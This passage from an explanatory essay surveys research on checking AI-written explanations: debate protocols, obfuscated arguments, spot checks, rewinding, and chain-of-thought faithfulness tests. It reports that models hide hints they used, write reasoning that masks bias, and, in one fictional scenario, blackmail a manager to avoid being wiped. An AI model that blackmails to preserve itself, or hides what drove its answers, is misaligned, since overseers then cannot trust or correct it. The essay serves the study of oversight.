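The judge doesn't always have to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The two sides agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see, from what both sides accept, that the free functor must be unique.

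Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only questions whose answers have a short proof. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power. With real models, debate depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question.

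The paper's one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. An auditor should therefore make an author commit to a full claim before questioning it. However, the experiment provides little evidence about explanations, because the players could not lie about a pixel.

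### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had to know less than the debaters, so the team accepted only people who passed a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. They then ran into a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often build what the researchers called an obfuscated argument, which contained a fatal error that neither side could locate.

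In their method for building one, the debater starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. The debater defends that subclaim with another one chosen the same way, and keeps repeating the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

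A version in formal logic leads to the tree with 2²⁰ leaves. Suppose an author wants to defend a false claim F. It chooses an unrelated statement A that nobody can settle, such as that a particular uncalculated digit of π is even. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Together these two claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but neither debater knows which.

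The author can split every claim X again by choosing a new unsettled statement B and making two claims. The first is that B implies X, and the second is that if B implies X, then X is true. If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false. If the original claim is false, 20 rounds of splitting produce 2²⁰ leaves, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them.

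The opponent may have a strong independent reason to think F is false, but at each split it can only guess which side contains the error. One such debate therefore reaches the false leaf with probability 1 in 2²⁰, which is no better than checking one random leaf.

The judge can't reject every argument that an opponent says contains an error, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Each was less than half finished but already had around 20 to 30 claims, and an error in any one of many of these could have undermined the conclusion. In one argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf for the honest side to win, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

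Some obfuscated arguments, unlike the ones about physics, are easy to recognise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, though a quick test shows that it isn't prime. An author could still claim that it is prime by picking a number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. An honest opponent can't tell which half is false, but could explain to the judge that finding a factor is far harder than checking the proof behind the test, so the failure to find one is little evidence that the number is prime.

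As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They reported no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The study is good evidence that obfuscated arguments occur in ordinary subjects, but it does not measure how often they would fool a judge. The researchers concluded that people should trust a long argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

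### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to remove the places where an author could hide a flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this by requiring the author to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent predicts what a person would say about each step and names one that is wrong. The human judge looks only at that step.

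The trick with π no longer works under this rule. A person can't judge an uncalculated digit directly, so the author would have to write out the calculation.

"Doubly efficient" means that the judge and the honest debater both need only a reasonable amount of computing power. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge's side of the protocol needs time proportional to S log T. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A further theorem covers human judgements that vary at random, and the researchers also proved it in Lean.

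The paper's main example is a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would judge only the same small number of sentences, however long the contract was. The theorem assumes the models can predict human judgements well, which is more plausible for routine clauses than for unusual ones.

Writing everything out is feasible for the tree in this section. At 100 tokens per leaf, 2²⁰ leaves come to about 105 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes equations. But the number of tokens doubles with each extra level. A tree with 40 levels would need about 110 trillion tokens, roughly 850 times as many as those agents wrote.

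*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have a short argument that another model can judge, while the version a person can judge is far too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano observe that people have the same difficulty, since an expert can often be 90% sure of an answer for good reasons without being able to write an argument in which a layperson could verify every step.

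### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to exploring a single path through the tree, but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. The author model becomes the prover, and the opponent becomes the estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
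2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim. At the bottom, a person judges the leaf.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new probabilities for the subclaims. If they differ in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses. In the last round, the protocol compares the earlier probability with the human judgement instead. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so a dishonest estimator's earlier gains can't make up for its loss when it is caught at the end.

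Suppose the prover uses the obfuscated argument with 2²⁰ leaves. The estimator assigns a high probability to F being false but can't locate the error. It therefore predicts that exactly one of the two subclaims is false, with equal probability for each. It does the same at every level, which gives each leaf about a one in a million chance of being false. The prover has to find a leaf for which this estimate is badly wrong. Only the false leaf would do, and the prover can't locate it either. Almost any path ends at a true leaf, which the estimator had already rated 99.9999% likely to be true, so the prover gains almost nothing, and the hidden error now favors the estimator.

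A prover that planted an error knows where it is, so the estimator needs enough computing power to work out whatever the prover could use against it. The paper proves that some estimator can always do this well enough on average, with not too much more computing power than the prover. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so q has to be small.

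#### Stable and delicate arguments

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. Suppose the subclaims have definite true answers, and someone changes some of those answers at random, each with probability at most ε. A split of the conclusion into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε and every way of coordinating the changes, so a smaller ρ means the conclusion is less sensitive to errors in the subclaims.

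For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If we reverse 50 of the 200 at random, each has a 1/4 chance of being reversed and the conclusion always changes, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead holds only when all 200 of its subclaims are true, we can reverse one at random. Each then has a 1/200 chance of being reversed and the conclusion still always changes, so ρ = 200.

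The protocol rejects delicate arguments even when they are correct. Suppose an argument is a tree with 2²⁰ leaves, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can give it the same probabilities as it would give the obfuscated argument. Its verdict on the main claim is then completely wrong, but its probability for each leaf is off by only one in a million, so an honest prover has no large mistake to point to. Because the two debates look the same, a rule that accepted this argument would also have to accept the obfuscated one.

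The effect on efficiency is just as large. With d levels of splits, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. If every claim rests on two subclaims and needs both, ρ = 2, and 20 levels take about 2²⁰ debates, no fewer than when the opponent picks its path at random. If every claim instead rests on three true subclaims and needs only two of them, ρ = 1.5. Twelve levels then have 531,441 leaves but take on the order of 1.5¹², or about 130, debates.

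Mathematical proofs are usually delicate because one false lemma can ruin the result. The researchers suggest that a future protocol might use Lean for mathematical subclaims and keep the estimates for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

This account follows the paper's July 2026 version. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now coauthors, found the mistake and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

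The corrected theorem still leaves two gaps for an auditor. It shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so the theorem doesn't show how to train one. Its guarantee also applies to the average over many questions, not to each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to reward correct answers during training, and winning one debate does not certify an explanation.

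### Arguments that survive a few errors

All these forms of debate need one model to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic, along with the assumption that both models are equally capable. If both models are inclined to leave an error alone, the judge may never learn of it.

Their alternative doesn't require trusting either model, but it does require the argument to be robust. They treat the argument as a computation that follows fixed rules and makes many queries to a source that the auditor can't look inside, such as human judgement or a large database. The computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

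Suppose a model claims a false output for a computation of this kind. If the rest of its calculation is right, more than a fraction ε of the answers it used must be false. By the sampling rule in the previous section, about 3/ε random checks will then find a false answer 95% of the time, whether the computation involves a million questions or a trillion.

This does not solve the problem of the tree with one false leaf. When every answer matters, a verifier has to check nearly all of them, and Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a 2025 proof that no efficient method of this kind works for all computations. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement anyway, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a million human judgements all being right isn't worth much.

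They also suggest making a task robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. How much this helps depends on where the redundancy is. If an author asks each of the 2²⁰ leaf questions three times, a liar can still overturn the conclusion by falsifying two answers out of more than three million. In the 12-level tree where any two of three subclaims are enough, a liar has to falsify two subclaims under each claim they falsify, which means at least 2¹² = 4,096 of the 531,441 leaves (0.77%). About 390 random checks would find at least one false leaf 95% of the time.

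Stability and robustness therefore favour the same kinds of argument, but misjudging them carries different risks. Prover-estimator debate may reject a true conclusion if the argument is not stable, while spot checks may accept a false one if it is not robust. Suppose an auditor assumes that ε is 0.1 (10%) and makes 30 checks, but the conclusion changes if just over 0.1% of the answers are wrong. A liar who falsifies that many answers would escape detection about 97% of the time.

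### Rewinding the model

Spot checks work only if the model's answers are fixed before the auditor chooses which ones to check. If the complete list of answers is too long to send, the auditor has to ask for single entries. A dishonest model could then answer those questions truthfully while claiming an output that would require many false answers.

Chen, Kalai and Xi make this harder by having the model send checksums of its answers, short summaries that later replies have to match. The judge's side still has to do a lot of work, unless it accepts a guarantee that relies on cryptography. They also give a protocol for a source that can be written as a low-degree polynomial. It needs only one query to the source and doesn't require the computation to be robust. Any database can be written this way, but it isn't clear that human judgement can.

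Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that an auditor can control the machine a model runs on. In outline, their method has four stages:

1. The model carries out the computation and settles on a long record of its answers and calculations. The record uses an error-correcting code, which spreads the information out so that the auditor can test all of it by reading a few entries.
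2. The auditor saves the model's state.
3. To read an entry, the auditor restores the saved state and asks for that entry alone. The auditor restores the state again before asking for another.
4. The auditor uses these entries to test whether the record leads to the claimed output. The auditor also picks random answers from the record and compares them with what the outside source really says.

The model answers each question from the same saved state, which contains none of the other questions. Its reply to a given question therefore doesn't depend on what else the auditor asks, and its possible replies form a fixed list. This holds even if the model randomises its replies, provided that the saved state includes its source of randomness.

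Barnes and Christiano had used a similar idea against ambiguous debaters. Under their rules for models, an opponent could question a copy of a debater saved when it made a statement. They couldn't copy people, so in their human experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

For robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that a false output passes one run with probability at most 1/3, and repeated runs make this probability as small as the auditor likes. The honest model's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee uses no cryptography and holds against a cheating model with unlimited computing power. Cryptographic guarantees rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and the researchers note that these assumptions are under increasing scrutiny because of AI. They cite AI-discovered results from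 October 2026 against one such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

#### The test with 76 queries

Guan and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, using the same kind of six-pixel classifier as Irving and colleagues. Given a picture and a candidate digit, a program ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether the classifier chose that digit for most of them. The number of sets ranged from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶).

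To keep the chance of accepting a false output below one in a trillion, the verifier needed about 76 queries to the classifier at every size. At the largest size, this was 840,000 times fewer queries than running the program directly. The number stayed the same because robustness barely changed, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. With ε = 0.31, it takes 77 checks to bring the chance of missing every false answer below 2⁻⁴¹, the limit the researchers set for this part of the error.

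The time savings were smaller. The verifier was slower than running the program directly below about seven million queries, and took about an eighth as long at the largest size. The model's side took about 60 times as long as running the program. These figures understate the benefit for judgements that take longer to make, because the researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance, so each query took almost no time.

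The test measured how much work the method takes. All the reported runs used an honest prover, so they didn't test how well the method detects dishonest ones, and that protection rests on the theorem. The task also didn't need a prover because, as the paper acknowledges, anyone could estimate a majority by looking at about as many random sets of pixels as the verifier did. The method becomes useful when a program does something more complicated with the answers, or uses earlier answers to choose the next question.

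#### What rewinding requires

The researchers chose 50 pictures on which the program was fairly robust, and could calculate ε exactly because they had all the classifier's answers. An auditor of a real explanation would have to estimate ε without that knowledge, or require a form of argument that guarantees it.

For a general computation, the verifier also has to read the full description once in advance, which takes time roughly proportional to the computation's size. This preprocessing is worthwhile if the auditor checks the same procedure on many inputs. Most explanations are one-offs, so an auditor would save little human reading unless a computer did the preprocessing. Procedures with a short, repetitive description, such as the majority vote in the test, don't need this preprocessing.

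Finally, the model must have no memory outside the state that the auditor restores. If it can write a note to a file, a website or another model and read it after a rewind, it can find out what the auditor has already asked, and the guarantee fails. This is a serious restriction for agents that use tools, because the auditor would have to rewind their whole working environment or cut them off from it during questioning. Restoring a large model before every query also takes time, which the paper's figures don't include.

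### Theorems and trials

None of these papers tests its method on long explanations written by language models. The guarantees for recursive debate, doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and robust computations are theorems about idealised models and judges. The trials used people answering physics questions, or programs classifying handwritten digits. The problem of obfuscated arguments is the only finding here that came from watching people argue in ordinary language, and it is evidence against recursive debate.

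Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite other experiments, most with language models as both debaters and judges, that gave some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. Much of that work gave both debaters the same role, so it did not test whether an estimator can protect a judge from a flaw that nobody can find. For future experiments, they suggest having both models read an argument step by step and comparing the probabilities they give to each claim. They also recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adjusted to its latest strategy.

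An auditor could use spot checks with a guarantee on a written explanation only after someone had turned the explanation into a fixed procedure that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. A model doing this conversion might silently repair or hide an error, so it would be safer for the author to write the procedure from the start, with several independent lines of support for each important claim.

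## Testing whether the stated steps led to the answer

All the checks so far test whether an explanation is correct, but even a correct explanation can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. The model may have reached the answer before writing the steps, or the steps may leave out whatever decided it. This matters a lot to someone who reads the steps to predict how the model will answer the next question. It hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which establishes its theorem however the author found it.

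*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumés differed only in the name, which suggested the candidate's gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity when they do this task, but earlier work had found that the names affect their decisions. The model might instead write that the candidate is overqualified, which could well be true. An auditor who checked every step would then find nothing wrong, even though the model is biased.

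### Hints that go unmentioned

One way to detect such omissions is to add something to a question that could influence the answer, and see whether the chain mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged this in its chain. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. It also reports that the chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, and that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

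Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong option. One hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times.

| Hint | Switches | Chain acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
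| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models were not reliably better.

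These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the original study and 74.8% in Young's. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the original study, and the judges may have applied different standards. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hint, a classifier that began by searching for key phrases gave 97.3%, while a model judging whether the answer depended on the hint gave 53.9%. Changing the classifier moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh.

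An auditor who sees only the final response will miss most cases where a hint influenced the answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final responses did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its responses. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, though a short response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

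Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model went on to do. But reasoning can match a model's later behaviour and still omit the reason for it.

Written steps that don't mention a hint may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When models were given a larger budget for generating text, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the steps.

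Macar and colleagues traced how a hint can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. They found 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it was probably reconsidering less.

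Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The model did reason its way to the answer, but the hint affected which facts it recalled and which doubts it raised. In the hiring study, differences in which sentences appeared accounted on average for 77.5% of the gap between a Black woman's name and a White man's, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. An auditor would not find a single dishonest sentence in either case.

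### Why nobody can test every combination

A hint test covers only the influences the experimenter thought of. An auditor can test which written steps mattered by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes, but the effect of one step can depend on which others are present.

A complete test would run the model on every subset of the steps. A chain of n steps has 2ⁿ subsets, so running each subset once would take 1,048,576 runs for 20 steps and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Because the model's output varies from run to run, each subset would also need many runs.

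With all those results, the auditor could calculate each step's Shapley value, which *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions as a way of rating the parts of a chain. A step's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the probability of the answer, taken over every possible order of adding the steps one at a time. If either of two steps is enough for the model to reach the answer, whichever comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 1/2. Deleting just one of them from the full chain would change nothing, so a test that deletes one step at a time would make both look useless.

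Averaging over a random sample of orders avoids the 2ⁿ runs. But many of the resulting texts would be missing most of their steps and look unlike anything the model would write.

### Cutting the chain short and planting errors

Less demanding tests change one thing at a time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues: asking for an answer before the reasoning, inserting a mistake, rewording the steps, and replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the model answers first, or when its steps contain a mistake or are replaced with filler, the model may not have needed the steps as written. When the steps are only reworded, however, a model that relies on their meaning should keep its answer.

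*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so the model must have done some useful computation that it never wrote down. A chain can therefore omit part of the work even if the model uses every step in it.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors on a large scale. They took chains in which Gemma-2-9B-IT had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The last column of the table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

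| Questions | Accuracy before the changes | Wrong after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| School and professional subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model relied on its written steps more when the questions were harder for it. The kind of error could explain some of the difference, because only the word problems had altered numbers. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of continuations ended in a wrong answer. The figure for the hard reasoning tasks is probably too high, because the scoring program misread some correct answers. In a random sample, two people judged that 24% of continuations on these tasks followed the error, compared with 15% for MMLU and none for the word problems, so the order of the three stays the same.

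The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was much harder to mislead, giving wrong answers in at most 16.8% of continuations on any of the three sets. All three models are small, and Jia and Mu did not test any with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Right answers after planted errors

To study models that recover from errors, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of four models that write a long trace before giving a final response. In one example, the planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried the error through its trace and concluded that the answer was $20, but its final response gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake.

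Three DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55% to 78% of cases on primary-school problems and 41% to 59% on competition problems. On the primary-school problems, they openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the error openly, in 42.7% of cases on the primary-school problems and 81.9% on the competition problems.

A silent recovery may mean that the model did not use the faulty step, or that it noticed the error and corrected it without writing this down. Jia and Mu take the first view and call such chains decorative. Phan and colleagues take the second and say the models have a hidden ability to criticise their own work.

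Phan and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the answers, or had ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. The models still recovered on new problems that were not public, and they still recovered when the researchers hid the question. The second test is less decisive than it looks, because a trace usually repeats the numbers in the question, and a model could redo the calculation from those numbers without detecting an error.

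The models' internal activity provides better evidence for silent correction. Phan and colleagues compared this activity in runs that recovered from an error and in ordinary runs. Adding the average difference to Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it worked raised its accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made the models about five percentage points better at finding errors in ProcessBench chains. So the difference is related to detecting errors, though this doesn't show that every recovery was a correction. Both readings could be right for different cases.

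When an error planted in a step does not change the answer, the model may have ignored the step or silently corrected the error. Deleting the step is one way to tell which. If the model still reaches the same answer, it probably didn't need the step. If it no longer does, silent correction is more likely. Either way, the chain is not a faithful record, since it contains a step the model did not use or omits a correction it made.

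Models seem much worse at silently recovering from their own errors than from planted ones. On primary-school problems without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces. In 1.9% of all runs, the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. The model therefore recovered from about 11% of its wrong conclusions, the highest rate of any model on either set. This makes sense, because a planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to spot, while a model's own errors tend to involve things it finds hard. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model quietly fixed its own error just because it can fix planted ones.

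### Resampling one step at a time

Instead of writing a replacement for a step, an auditor can let the model write one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of each sentence in a chain this way:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations, so that the model writes something else in its place.
2. Discard the continuations in which the new sentence means nearly the same as the old one.
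3. Sample 100 continuations from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare how often each answer appears in the two groups.

This method uses the same kind of sampling as continuation labels, but it compares the answers with each other instead of with an answer key, so it also works on questions with no known answer.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, the sentence's importance is

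Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

Suppose a model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% of those without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. It would be 0 if the sentence did not change how often the model gave each answer.

The continuations from just after one sentence also serve as those from just before the next, so each sentence needs only 100 new ones. A 100-sentence chain still takes 10,000 continuations. The chains in the study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If continuations are about as long as the text they replace, testing one such chain means generating about 30 million tokens. The results are still noisy. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, a sentence has to change the split by about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance. The discards in step 2 raise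 that threshold.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains from a DeepSeek-R1 model, two for each of ten hard mathematics problems. In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five base-16 digits make 5 × 4 = 20 binary digits. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed that accuracy rose sharply at that sentence.

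The older test of cutting the chain short and forcing an answer missed this because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across all the chains, that test rated calculations as the most important sentences. Resampling gave more weight to plans and expressions of doubt, since the calculations often followed automatically once the model had chosen a plan.

A model may also restate a deleted sentence's idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to resample before the idea stays out, and they call this count the sentence's resilience. They then measure the sentence's importance using only the continuations in which nothing similar appears.

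The researchers tried this on a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their chains included sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences were easy to remove, usually within four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (importance 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. The statements about survival seem to have been mostly commentary, even though a reader looking for the model's motive would naturally have picked them. The researchers do not consider this one scenario conclusive about whether models try to preserve themselves.

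The same experiments support the common objection that planted errors make a chain unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the blackmail chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains changed the outcome very little on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model continued as if the sentence weren't there after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of its own. Handwritten edits can therefore make a chain look less important than it is.

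Jia and Mu reply that models often have to work with text they didn't write, such as search results, the output of other programs, or reasoning that someone has edited. Planting errors is a fair way to test how a model handles such text, but it is a poorer guide to how a model uses its own steps.

### Steps that back each other up

Deletion and resampling can underestimate the importance of a step when another step supports the same answer. In the binary-digits chain, the model calculated that 66666 in base 16 is 419,430 in decimal, and later checked the conversion. If either calculation is enough to support the answer, removing one will have little effect. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Resampling until an idea stops reappearing helps when the model repeats itself, but may not help when a different argument leads to the same conclusion.

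*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that, for most general-purpose models, single steps were rarely necessary to reach the answer. Claude Opus scored at most 15% on this measure of necessity across six tasks, although it answered 86% to 96% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% on primary-school problems. The paper calls reasoning with low scores decorative. That may be right for easy questions that a model can answer immediately, but careful reasoning that checks everything twice could also score low.

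Testing pairs of steps would find some of the backups. A 100-step chain has 4,950 pairs, so testing them all with 100 continuations each takes 495,000 runs. Testing every group of three takes about 16 million. It takes fewer runs to work out from the text which steps support the same conclusion and remove those steps together.

### Using importance to decide what to check

A step's importance measures its effect on the answer, not whether the step is correct. In the binary-digits chain, the most important step was the decision that led to the correct answer, but in a chain with a wrong answer, it may well be the mistake.

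Importance is still useful for deciding what to read first. An auditor can multiply a verifier's estimate of the chance that a step is wrong by the step's effect on the answer. Suppose one step has a 30% chance of being wrong but changes the probability of the answer by only 2 percentage points, while another has a 10% chance of being wrong and changes it by 50 points. The products are 0.006 and 0.05, so the auditor should check the second step first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

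The auditor can do this with 2,000 runs instead of the full 10,000. Sampling 100 continuations at the start of a 100-step chain and another 100 after every tenth step takes 1,100 runs. If the answers change most between steps 40 and 50, sampling 100 continuations after each of the nine steps in between takes another 900. This method can miss two large effects that cancel out within the same ten steps.

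An error can matter even in a step that scores low on importance. The step may have no effect on the answer because another step makes it redundant, and that other step may contain the same mistake. Or it may come after the model has settled on its answer, when hardly anything it writes affects the result. A false claim at that point that the model has checked its work would score close to zero, but it could easily persuade a reader to trust the rest.

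A step's importance also depends only on how this model answered this question, and people may use the steps for other purposes. The planted error, 3 + 4 = 6, had no effect on the model's final answer of $18, but a student who follows the written steps will get $20.

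## Measuring how many errors the audit misses

If an audit reports no errors, either the chain has none or the verifier missed them. How likely each is depends on the verifier's recall, the share of real errors it flags. Suppose half of a model's chains contain one error, and the verifier never flags a sound chain. If its recall is 95%, a chain it passes has about a 5% chance of being faulty. The chance is 23% if its recall is 70%, and 44% if its recall is 20%.

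Recall also lets an auditor estimate the total number of errors. If a verifier with 70% recall finds seven real errors in a collection of chains, it has probably missed about three more. To measure recall, the auditor has to test the verifier on chains whose errors they already know, because nobody knows what it missed in the original collection.

### Where known errors come from

The easiest method is to plant errors. The auditor takes explanations that seem sound, introduces errors into some of the steps, and counts how many of these errors the verifier flags. If it flags 14 of 20, its estimated recall is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Planting 100 errors would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

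Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors models make themselves, because a changed step can clash with the text around it. The share of planted errors a verifier catches also depends on who wrote the original chain. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests verifiers on 6,500 medical reasoning chains with planted errors. The paper's own verifier caught 69.1% of the wrong steps in chains that a language model had originally written, and 81.3% in the rest. Four of the six other verifiers tested also caught a smaller share in the model-written chains. An auditor who plants errors in human-written explanations could therefore overestimate a verifier's recall on a model's explanations.

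Chains with step labels contain errors that models made naturally. However, the labels cover only errors that people could find, and often only those on which several people agreed. Published corrections provide real errors from long research arguments, but only those that somebody noticed and the author admitted. Expert referees can explain what is wrong as well as where, but their reports are scarce, and referees miss errors too.

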